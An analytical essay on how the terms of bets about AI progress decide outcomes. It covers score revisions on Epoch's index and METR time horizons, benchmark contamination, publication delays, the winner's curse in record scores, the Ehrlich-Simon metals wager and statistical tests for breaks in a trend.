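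Two people might bet on whether the record on the index will rise by at least 15 points in a year. The record starts at 150 and ends at 166, but during the year Epoch revises the starting score to 152. Using the starting score published when the bet began, the rise is 16 points and "yes" wins. Using the latest figures for both dates, it is 14 and "no" wins. The second method is usually better because both scores come from the same fit, but the bettors need to agree on it in advance.

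Even a bet on a growth rate needs to name the source of the figure. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's in-house version of the index shows progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. Both figures could be right, because they cover different periods, but someone who bet on more than 15 points a year would win by OpenAI's figure and lose by Epoch's.

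### Training towards the test

Even if a test has no faults, scores on it can rise because the developer has trained the system on the test's tasks or very similar ones. The system may then be no better at anything else.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin tried to find out how many tasks in METR's original suite models might have seen in training. He identified 35 of the 46 task families from its main collection of software problems. Eleven had solutions publicly available online, and for another ten the tasks were public, so models may have seen material from 60% of the families he identified. He argues that this could have raised scores on some tasks more than others, making it hard to know what a success means.

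Exposure to public tasks doesn't prove that a model memorised them, and METR found no sign that memorisation explained Opus 4.6's strong results on such tasks. One reader replied to Witkin that the graph clearly contains some signal, and that critics should predict how far the results will carry over to other work. The reader thought METR's later study of other kinds of task had already contradicted the expectation that the trend would be confined to software. This is a fair reply to Witkin's conclusion that the graph "cannot be saved", but it doesn't show how much of any single score comes from memorisation.

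FrontierMath allows a check on whether an OpenAI model has learned the answers. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and can see the statements and solutions for all but 50. A model that had learned the answers should do better on the 250 problems OpenAI can see than on the 50 it can't. But for scores around 50%, the standard error is 3.2 points on the larger set and 7.1 on the smaller one, so the gap would have to be more than about 15 points to be distinguishable from noise. The check would probably miss an advantage of five or ten points, which could decide a bet on which company leads.

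### Selective reporting

Developers can choose the benchmarks, the harness and the results they publish, so a bet that accepts any company's own figures favours "yes".

Decisions about unclear cases can also cause errors that more data does not remove. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's September 2026 charts on its research agents left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents succeed on 40 of 100 tasks, fail on 40 and leave 20 unclear, the success rate without the unclear cases is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The Rundown AI also reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help, so "success" in those charts didn't mean that an agent had worked alone.

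Independent testers can reduce this problem, but only if they can publish what they find. METR spent 11 weeks examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

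Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help its competitors, which is plausible and doesn't imply that the hidden evidence was unfavourable. METR could also state its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Still, someone who had bet that progress at Anthropic would double in speed would have to accept METR's judgement on a result very close to that threshold.

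### Scales without equal units

Lewis's main objection would apply even to honest, error-free scores. To say that progress is speeding up, you need a scale with equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer. He argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Scores can rank systems without showing how far apart they are. If one student gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

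Lewis applies this to each of the main measures. A percentage point may be easy to gain in the middle of a test and hard to gain near the top. The index's units depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes for every benchmark, and other curves can fit the data just as well, so the index only seems to solve this problem. The time horizon is in minutes, which are equal units of time but not necessarily of capability. On the figures Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had 719. If each added minute were an equal gain in capability, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

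Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons may come more from how long tasks take people than from how AI improves. The time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder for them, so steady gains in ability would look like repeated doublings in task length. He also suggests that the index and the time horizon both seem to speed up in 2024 because newer tests separate strong systems more sharply and concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which that year's new models were good at. Two measures that share this bias would agree even if AI progress hadn't sped up. Lewis says this is consistent with the data but far from conclusive.

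The choice of units can decide a bet. Suppose the record goes from 5 hours to 10 in one year and from 10 to 20 in the next. Someone who bet on more progress in the second year wins if progress is measured in hours, since the record rose by 10 hours instead of 5. They lose if it is measured in doublings, since the record doubled once each year.

However, once a bet's terms name a unit, the lack of a perfect scale doesn't affect who is paid, and a pattern that has held for years is still useful for predicting the next score. Lewis's argument applies to what people conclude afterwards. He advises arguing about specific, concrete quantities where possible, and he thinks economic figures are the least bad summary of AI's effects.

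### Benchmarks and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam estimates the gap between benchmarks and work inside AI companies. He estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. For comparison, he estimates benchmark time horizons using a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. This gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the respective real-task figures.

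Part of the gap exists because the two measures time different people. METR mostly times skilled people who are new to the problem, while a company's researchers know their own code. Witkin cites a test in which METR's engineers fixed problems in their own software 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders did. If OpenAI's estimates assume people that familiar with the code, the 33-fold gap shrinks to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam allows for a difference of up to 10-fold, which would leave a gap of about 3-fold.

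The rest may come from the messiness of real work. METR's tasks are scored automatically and don't involve other people, and a single mistake rarely does much harm. According to Witkin, no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but the result supports Naam's view that tidy tests overstate what systems can do at work.

Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, seems to suggest otherwise:

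| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's curve turns these figures into rough time horizons. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two bands, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. But the curve becomes flatter, so the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. A bet that the horizon on OpenAI's own work would double between March and October would win if it used the 50% horizon but lose if it used the 80% horizon.

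Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% figures extrapolate from tasks that take hours to tasks that take minutes. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an upward adjustment. Still, the calculation shows that Naam and OpenAI could both be right if agents have become much better at long tasks but remain unreliable on short ones. Marcus raises the same concern about reliability when he objects to treating 50% success as the standard.

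The agents may also have improved less than OpenAI's table suggests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Success rates varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing this code, the average would be 36%. An even split would raise it to 52% without the agents getting better at either job. The figures could instead understate the improvement, since people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust an agent.

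Other evidence from OpenAI is just as mixed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Researchers credited people with most of the central ideas behind the company's latest models. Yet 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). This is evidence against the idea that progress exists only on benchmarks, though the people polled build the product.

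Anyone betting on next year's version of the 46% figure would need OpenAI to keep the mix of tasks the same. The surest way is to score every new model on a fixed set of tasks. But that set would be another benchmark, and developers could train their models towards it.

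## How start dates, end dates and record scores sway the result

People could disagree about the pace of progress because they compared different models, even if the tasks were fixed and no developer had trained for them. On METR's estimates for 2025, the time-horizon record was doubling every 50 days or every 188 days, depending on which two models you compare.

### Doubling times from two models

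METR's Time Horizon 1.1 table of January 2026 gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 121 for o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. The number of doublings between two models is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the later horizon to the earlier one. The doubling time is the number of days between their releases divided by the number of doublings. From o3 to GPT-5, the ratio is 214/121 = 1.77, or 0.823 doublings. OpenAI released them 113 days apart, so the doubling time is 113/0.823 = 137 days.

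| Models compared | Days apart | Growth | Doubling time | Doubling time on the original suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 51 | 2.02-fold | 50 days | 68 days |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 1.77-fold | 137 days | 204 days |
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 | 109 | 1.50-fold | 188 days | 102 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 273 | 5.33-fold | 113 days | 115 days |

On the newer suite, progress seems to slow to about a quarter of its early pace, while on the original suite it slows and then speeds up again. The doubling time for the whole period is almost the same on both suites because errors matter less over a longer period.

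The starting model can decide a bet. Suppose someone bet that the record would double at least every four months, or about 122 days, until Opus 4.5 came out. They would win if the bet started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives a doubling time of 113 days, but lose if it started from o3, which came out 51 days later. From o3, the record doubled 1.40 times in 222 days, a doubling time of 158 days.

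Growth measured between just two models is very uncertain, judging by METR's published intervals, which come from redrawing its tasks at random. GPT-5's interval spans a factor of about four, or two doublings. A 95% interval is about four standard errors wide, so the standard error is about half a doubling, and Opus 4.5's is about the same. If the two errors are unrelated, the standard error of the growth from one model to the other is about 0.75 doublings. The measured growth was 0.58 doublings, so the 95% range runs from a fall of almost half between the two models to a doubling every 53 days.

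Errors that the models share cancel out in this comparison. Their size is unknown, so the last column of this table assumes a correlation of 0.8:

| Models compared | Doubling time | 95% range, unrelated errors | 95% range, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 50 days | 24 days to no growth | 33 to 104 days |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 137 days | 55 days to no growth | 78 to 553 days |
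| GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 | 188 days | 53 days to no growth | 88 days to no growth |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 113 days | 72 to 259 days | 90 to 153 days |

Even with the generous assumption, the last successive pair is compatible with no growth. The whole period gives a more useful answer, but it depends on how correlated the errors are. A seven-month doubling time (about 213 days) is still plausible if the errors are unrelated, but not if their correlation is 0.8.

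### The choice of starting point

METR also fits trend lines to many models at once, and these depend on the start date too. The doubling time is 196 days for a line starting in 2019, 131 days for one starting in 2023 and 89 days for one starting in 2024. Extending these rates for a year from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes gives about 19, 37 and 92 hours. Two people who bet that "the trend will continue" could therefore expect very different records.

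Revising a score at the start of the period can matter as much as revising one at the end. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the original suite and 131 days on the later one. METR attributes the change to lower estimates for older models and higher ones for recent models. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by more than half, which by itself more than doubles the growth from that model to any later one.

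Some starting points also make the next few doublings easier. Fithian fitted a flexible curve that relates the time a task takes a person to its difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one. A bet that started from GPT-4's horizon of about three and a half minutes would count about three doublings for a fairly small gain in ability. This may explain part of the fast growth since 2023, but the four models in the tables above all have horizons of an hour or more, where the curve is close to a straight line.

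A starting model that is above the trend line makes later progress look slow. In the argument over plex's market on Manifold, one trader pointed out that o3 was slightly above the line for a four-month doubling time, so anyone who measured from o3 would find slower growth. Suppose the true doubling time is four months and the starting estimate is half a doubling too high. After a year, the record seems to have doubled 2.5 times instead of three, which gives a doubling time of 4.8 months. After six months, it seems to have doubled once instead of 1.5 times, which gives a doubling time of six months.

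This is a common risk, because people are most likely to propose a bet just after a surprising result. If the surprise was partly luck, the bet's starting score is too high. Albanie avoided this by starting from the trend line instead of Claude's score, though that gave "yes" an initial advantage.

### Records rise in steps

A record stays the same between releases, then jumps when a better model comes out. The measured doubling time therefore gets longer every day that nobody releases a better model and drops suddenly when someone does. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, the January table gives these results:

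| Last day of the bet | Record | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2025 | 121 minutes | 161 days |
| 7 August (GPT-5 released) | 214 minutes | 89 days |
| 23 November | 214 minutes | 148 days |
| 24 November (Opus 4.5 released) | 320 minutes | 113 days |

METR's January table leaves out some models, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which would have added a smaller step in November. AI progress surely didn't become nearly twice as fast overnight on 7 August. A bet on a four-month doubling time would have lost on the first and third of these dates and won on the other two.

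Percentage scores jump in the same way. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the record was 72.9% on 3 February 2026 and a reported 84.6% on 12 February. A bet that it would reach 80% by 10 February would have lost, but would have won with a deadline of 14 February. Treating those nine days as a trend gives a pace of 1.3 points a day, which would take the record to 100% before the end of the month.

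A single model release can upset a year-end forecast, as Opus 4.6 did to Cotra's. Her forecast of 14 January 2026, given in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with about 2.4 times its estimated horizon. At a doubling time of 196 days, that much growth would take about eight months.

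### Waiting for a measurement

A bet that uses METR's figures also depends on when METR publishes them. According to METR, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the software often breaks and staff have to restart them. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for cheating. The log of updates on METR's tracker shows how much the wait varies:

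| Model | Release | Added to the tracker | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April | 39 days |
| o3 | 16 April | 16 April | none |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 July | 11 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 6 August | none |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 19 December | 25 days |

METR must have had access to o3 and GPT-5 before their public release, since it couldn't have tested them in a day. A bet that counts only scores published by a deadline therefore favours developers who give METR early access.

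The doubling time depends on which dates the bettors use, because the wait between a model's release and METR adding it varies. If the wait were the same for every model, both ends of a comparison would move by the same number of days and the doubling time wouldn't change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 came out 51 days apart, but METR added them only 12 days apart. Someone who used the dates METR added them would get a doubling time of 12 days instead of 50.

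A delay in publishing scores can also leave an old score as the record after a better model is released. On the original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR added on 19 November 2025, had 173. That is 0.88 doublings in 217 days, or a doubling time of about eight months. Opus 4.5, released five days later, had a horizon of 289 minutes, which shortened the doubling time from o3 to about four and a half months. But METR didn't publish that figure until 19 December, so a bet that relied on the tracker at the end of November would have used the slower rate.

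The same thing happened at the end of the year. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, but METR didn't add its result until 4 February. Lee describes it as the record-holder before Opus 4.6, with a time horizon about half that model's 12 hours. Someone who bet that METR would publish a horizon above five and a half hours by the end of 2025 would have lost, but would have won if the bet had counted models by release date. Cotra's January forecast also started from an outdated record because GPT-5.2's result wasn't available yet.

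Some models never get a time horizon from METR, which warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In mid-2026, METR's tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without time horizons. If one of them had been the best model of the year, a market on METR's longest measured horizon would not have counted it.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

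The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, even if each score is equally likely to be too high or too low. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose five models would each solve 80% of a benchmark's tasks on average. The record is below 80% only if all five score below 80%, and the chance of that is 1 in 32.

With two models, the higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The gap has a standard error √2, or 1.41, times that of one score. If the errors are normally distributed, the average size of the gap is 0.8 times this, or 1.13 standard errors of one score. The bias is half of that, so the higher score is on average 0.56 standard errors above the true level. For five models, a numerical calculation gives a bias of 1.16 standard errors.

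The bias grows as people test more models. The next table assumes equally able models with unrelated errors of 1.2 points. Its last column uses the fact that, ignoring ties, the last of *n* equally able models to be tested has a 1 in *n* chance of setting a record.

| Models tested | Average bias of the record, in standard errors | In points | Average number of new records after the first model |
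|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

If companies release 20 models of the same ability, they will break the record two or three times by chance. Such luck can easily decide a bet on whether any model will pass a threshold score. If the true level of every model is 80%, the chance that at least one scores above 82% is 22% with five models and 62% with 20. Someone who bets "yes" might win because more companies released models that year.

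Models on real leaderboards differ in both ability and luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) estimated how much luck adds to the top score on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on that sample and compared the winner's score on the sample with its score on all the tasks. They then scaled down the average difference, because scores on a sample are noisier than scores on the full benchmark.

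Two systems shared first place among the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck contributed 0.9 points of that score. The two leaders each came first in about 30% of the samples, and the third-place system did so in 26%. Luck generally added more on smaller tests. Its contribution reached 3.9 points on a 50-task test of following instructions, but was only 0.1 points on a 988-task test.

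To check their method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half, chose the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The winner's score was off by 2.4 points on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.7. The estimate of 0.9 points for SWE-bench Verified may be low, because other ways of drawing the tasks gave 1.1 to 1.2 points and a simulation based on the benchmark gave 1.4.

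The SWE-bench record rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a record only if they lead by more than the estimated bias. That is sensible advice for any one record, but the seven small rises may still be real. The previous record was also partly luck, so much of the bias cancels when you compare the two. Luck also couldn't explain the whole year's gain. At least seven rises were 0.8 points or more, for a total of at least 5.6 points. Even 173 equally able systems would break the record fewer than five times on average after the first score, compared with the 13 times it rose in 2025.

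Developers can also get several chances with the same model. Three of the top seven systems on Xu and colleagues' list use Claude 4.5 Opus in different harnesses, with scores of 79.2%, 79.2% and 76.8%. Some harnesses are better than others, so part of the difference may be real. But each new harness is also another chance for a lucky score, and a bet on "the best score for any system" counts them all.

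Shared errors reduce the bias, because luck that all the models share doesn't affect which one scores highest. If the correlation between their errors is *r*, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). Suppose five models each have a true time horizon of 10 hours, and each estimate has a standard error of half a doubling. If the errors are unrelated, the longest estimate will typically be about 15 hours. If the correlation is 0.8, it will be about 12 hours, which still overstates the true horizon by one or two months of progress at recent rates.

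The upward bias in record scores affects growth rates only if it changes. When the starting and final records are both the best of five equally noisy scores, they are too high by the same amount on average. If testers tried five models in the first year and 20 in the second, luck would account for 0.7 standard errors of the rise. Bettors could reduce the problem by retesting the top-scoring system and using only the new score, although any advantage from tasks that happened to suit that system would remain.

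### Metal prices from 1980 to 1990

The best-known wager on a long-run trend shows how much the dates can matter. In 1980, the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would cost more in ten years, after adjusting for inflation. Ehrlich expected population growth to make resources scarce, while Simon expected people to find substitutes and new supplies. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. By 1990, all five were cheaper even before adjusting for inflation, and Simon won.

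Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, calculated who would have won the same bet in every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won in 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average return of 12.8%. 1980 to 1990 was one of his 15 worst periods.

Kiel and colleagues' evidence for Ehrlich is weaker than it looks because their 99 periods overlap, so a single surge in prices can produce up to ten wins for him. The data cover only about 11 separate decades. If each were a coin toss, the share of wins would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and Ehrlich's 61.6% is less than one standard error above 50%. An earlier study they cite found that Simon would have won five of the century's ten decades, as well as a bet on the whole century.

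The end date also affected this study. Ehrlich's highest ten-year return and highest 25-year return both came from periods ending in 2008. Kiel and colleagues were right that Simon's win is weak evidence about scarcity, but their own count would probably have favoured Ehrlich less if they had stopped in 2000, before prices rose sharply.

*Better lucky than good* (2022) treats the bet as an investment in which Simon sold short a portfolio that Ehrlich chose. It concludes that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he picks the portfolio carefully. A wider range of metals would have reduced the role of luck, because an unusual fall in the price of tin matters less among 20 metals than among five. People who bet on AI can likewise use an index of many benchmarks, although models released in the same month may still do unusually well on all of them.

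The comparison with AI has limits. Metal prices can drift for decades without a clear direction, so a longer bet wouldn't have helped much. Ehrlich would have won 59.5% of the time over 25-year periods, almost the same as over ten-year periods. AI scores have a strong upward trend, and a longer bet gives that trend time to outgrow the noise. On the other hand, researchers could test the metals bet on a century of prices. Most AI benchmarks saturate within a few years, so there are few other periods in which to replay a bet.

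### Global temperatures

Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on a second bet. In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a long list of new bets, but he refused them all because, as *Truth Serum* recounts, he thought they weren't really about human well-being. One of the bets was that the years 2002 to 2004 would be warmer on average than 1992 to 1994. Ehrlich and Schneider would have had a head start, because the starting years were unusually cool after haze from Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption blocked some sunlight.

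A warm starting year has the opposite effect. The Earth has been warming by about 0.02°C a year, while natural variation moves a typical year about 0.1°C above or below the trend. The difference between two years therefore has an error of about 0.14°C. This means a year is only slightly more likely than not to be warmer than the one before, and even a year ten years later would be cooler about 8% of the time. The year 2008 was cooler than 1998, which had a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide.

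The climate scientist James Annan reduced this problem by betting on averages. In 2005, he bet two Russian solar physicists $10,000 that the years 2012 to 2017 would be warmer than 1998 to 2003. If the years are independent, averaging six of them cuts the error in the comparison to about 0.06°C, much less than the 0.28°C of warming expected over the 14 years between the two periods. The later period was clearly warmer. Benjamin Santer and other climate scientists estimated in 2011 that it takes at least 17 years of data to identify the human influence on temperatures in the lower atmosphere.

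AI progress is much faster relative to its noise than global warming is. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew by 2.4 doublings in nine months, which is three to eight times the error, depending on how correlated the two models' errors are. A lucky benchmark record also stands until another system beats it, whereas an unusually warm year is usually followed by cooler ones.

People who bet on AI also usually disagree about how fast scores will rise rather than whether they will, and the speed is much harder to establish. Over those nine months, a doubling time of five months would produce 1.8 doublings and one of seven months would produce 1.3. That difference of half a doubling is about as large as the error.

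## Telling a change of trend from scatter

A growth rate calculated from two models ignores every score in between. Fitting a line to all the models in a period reduces the error, because lucky and unlucky scores partly cancel. But someone has to decide when the line starts and which models to include, and those decisions explain much of the disagreement about whether AI progress has sped up.

### Fitting a line to many models

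For time horizons, analysts usually fit the line as the AI 2026 survey does, by ordinary least squares through the logarithms of the horizons. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index need no logarithm, because steady progress already looks roughly straight on that scale. Least squares picks the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the points. If *x* is a model's release date and *y* its score, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages, then

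slope = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*)/Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²

A model released near the middle of the period has a small *x* − *x̄*, so its score hardly affects the slope. Models released near either end affect it most.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 make a small example. The growth from the first to the last gives a doubling time of 113 days, and a line through all four gives 120. The standard error of the slope is

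*s*/√Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²

where *s* is the typical distance of a model from the line, here about a third of a doubling. Four points leave very little data for estimating *s*, so the 95% range for the doubling time runs from 66 days to about 690.

The error shrinks with less scatter or more models, but it depends most on the length of the window. The next table assumes a true doubling time of four months, five new records a year at even intervals, and a known scatter of half a doubling.

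| Window | Records | Standard error, in doublings a year | 95% range for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 0.63 | 2.8 to 6.8 months |
| 2 years | 10 | 0.25 | 3.4 to 4.8 months |
| 4 years | 20 | 0.09 | 3.8 to 4.3 months |

The AI 2026 survey's question on METR's doubling time uses a 12-month window. On these assumptions, the fitted doubling time could easily be three or six months without any change in the underlying trend. A longer window gives a more precise estimate, but if the trend changed halfway through, that estimate averages the old rate and the new one.

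### Why a family of models counts for less

The table also assumes that each model's distance from the line is independent of the others'. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so they tend to share strengths and weaknesses. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 both fell, by 35% and 57%.

If one company's models span the whole window, a strength they share raises every point without changing the slope, but if they are all at one end, it does change the slope. Suppose the last five of the ten records in the two-year window come from one company, and the test suits its models, so their measured horizons are all half a doubling too high. The fitted rate rises from 3 doublings a year to 3.34, and the doubling time falls from 4 months to 3.6. This shift is larger than the standard error in the table, and adding a sixth model from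 the same company wouldn't reduce it.

METR's published intervals don't cover this risk, because METR redraws the tasks and runs but keeps the same models.

### METR's doubling times by window

METR published fits for three starting dates on both task suites, with 95% intervals for some of them:

| Models released since | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
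| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the newer suite, these doubling times equal 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year. The windows overlap, and the line from 2019 includes all the recent models. If progress did speed up, comparing that line's 196-day doubling time with the more recent ones therefore understates the difference between the early years and the recent ones.

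METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the long line in the right-hand column uses the old estimates for those models. Its slope is the same as before, but it fits slightly less well. The revised estimates shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, partly because GPT-4's estimates fell and they come at the start of that period, where they affect the slope most. They are much nearer the middle of the long line, where they affect the slope less.

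Whether the speed-up since 2023 can be told from no change depends on the task suite. On the original tasks, the interval of 129 to 211 days includes the long-run figure of 196. On Time Horizon 1.1, the interval ends at 161 days, below the long-run figure. METR says the old and new suites probably differ slightly in difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration since 2023 comes from the choice of tasks rather than from the models.

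The choice of suite also matters for the newest figures. Kinniment and colleagues used the TH2 suite for METR's update of November 2026, and press reports described task lengths as still doubling every few months. Even a doubling time of three and a half months, or about 107 days, would fall between the doubling times since 2023 and since 2024. It would be evidence against a return to seven months, but not evidence of a further speed-up.

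### Choosing the break after seeing the data

Starting the trend line in 2023 is easier to defend than starting it in 2024, because METR had no new estimates for models from before 2023 and so the available data fixed that date. Someone may choose 2024 because the graph looks steeper from there, but almost any scattered series looks steeper from some starting point.

Suppose progress is steady, and an analyst tests ten possible break dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

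A break test corrects for this by including the search in the calculation. The analyst simulates thousands of series with the same dates and scatter but no break, and records the largest break found in each. The break in the real data counts as significant only if it is larger than 95% of those. For a change in a single coefficient, with dates allowed anywhere in the middle 70% of the data, the threshold in standard tables is about three standard errors instead of the usual two or so.

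Another correction, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), penalizes a more complicated line for its extra flexibility. It adds ln *n* for every number the analyst estimates from *n* points. A bend adds two such numbers, its date and the new slope. METR had 11 record-setting models on Time Horizon 1.1. With that many points, a bent line scores better on BIC than a straight one only if it reduces the total squared error by at least 35%.

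The speed-up since 2024 is too large for ordinary scatter to explain, even after allowing for the search for a break date. The fitted rate is 2.2 doublings a year above the long-run rate. With six records over about 1.7 years and a scatter of half a doubling, the standard error would be about 0.35 doublings a year, so the difference is more than six standard errors. An error shared by the recent models could still account for some of the speed-up, and no break test corrects for that.

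New data avoid the search problem. METR's original paper noted in March 2025 that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points for this. Models released afterwards are a fair test because nobody had seen their scores when the paper came out. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the record doubled about every 113 days, or 3.7 months, which is consistent with the faster trend. This isn't decisive on its own, because if the errors in the two models' estimates are unrelated, the uncertainty range for the doubling time includes the old rate.

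### Four curves with the same past

People who agree that the trend has steepened can still disagree about its shape. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is a Bayesian reanalysis. It starts with a rough prior belief about each unknown quantity and updates it using the data. METR fits a curve to each model and then draws a line through the horizons, ignoring the errors in them. The reanalysis estimates everything at once, so its estimate of the trend accounts for errors in the horizons.

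It also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and they differ a lot. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for a model as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

The author fitted four shapes to the growth of models' ability: a straight line, which on the scale used means a constant doubling time; a quadratic curve, which bends upward; a power law, which could have bent either way but also bent upward; and a curve that levels off. All four had a Brier score of 0.067. This score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of success and the result, counted as 0 or 1. Their total log scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, which the author treats as a tie.

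The curves give very different forecasts. The levelling-off curve almost never reaches a 50% chance of success on a task that takes a person a month. With equal weight on the two upward-bending curves, the average date for AI to reach an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person 125 years is about April 2031. The straight line gives a date about 1.7 years later. The data barely favour one curve over another, so the choice between these dates depends almost entirely on the author's prior beliefs.

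One objection was that the bending curves fit badly back to 2019, so the author refitted all four to the longer series. The gaps between their scores shrank to about three points. However, with the older AI models included, the data had a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well. The longer series therefore strengthened the case for a break in the trend, but didn't restore the case for a straight line.

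A statistician who does some work with METR replied that he had built a similar Bayesian model and got different results for the 80% horizon. The reanalysis estimated about five minutes for the newest model then in the data, compared with METR's 42 minutes. His own estimates for recent leading models were about twice METR's. He agreed with the reanalysis's definition, which is based on how often a model succeeds on a random task of a given length. He suspected that the results differed because METR had estimated the lengths of some tasks rather than timing them. The reanalysis counts errors in those estimates as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the 80% horizon. He measured the variation only on tasks that people had completed.

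This matters a great deal for bets on the level of an 80% horizon, but less for bets on its growth. In the author's example, switching between two definitions whose horizons differ about tenfold moves the 2031 date by less than a year. The shape of the curve also matters little over a year. If the record doubles three times a year, and an upward bend steadily raises that rate by 20% over the next year, the bend adds only 0.3 doublings, which is less than the typical error in a single leading model's horizon.

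### Epoch's test on four measures

Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimated that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The later rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8.

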